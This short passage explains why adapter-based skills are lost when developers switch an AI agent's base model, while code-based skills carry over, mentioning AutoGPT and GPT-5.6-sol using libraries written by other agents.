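The greatest loss of trained skills comes when developers replace the model. Adapters work only with a compatible base model, as Li points out, so a developer who switches models may have to retrain every skill. Code skills carry over to any model that can call the same software, and both AutoGPT and GPT-5.6-sol benefited from libraries written by other agents.
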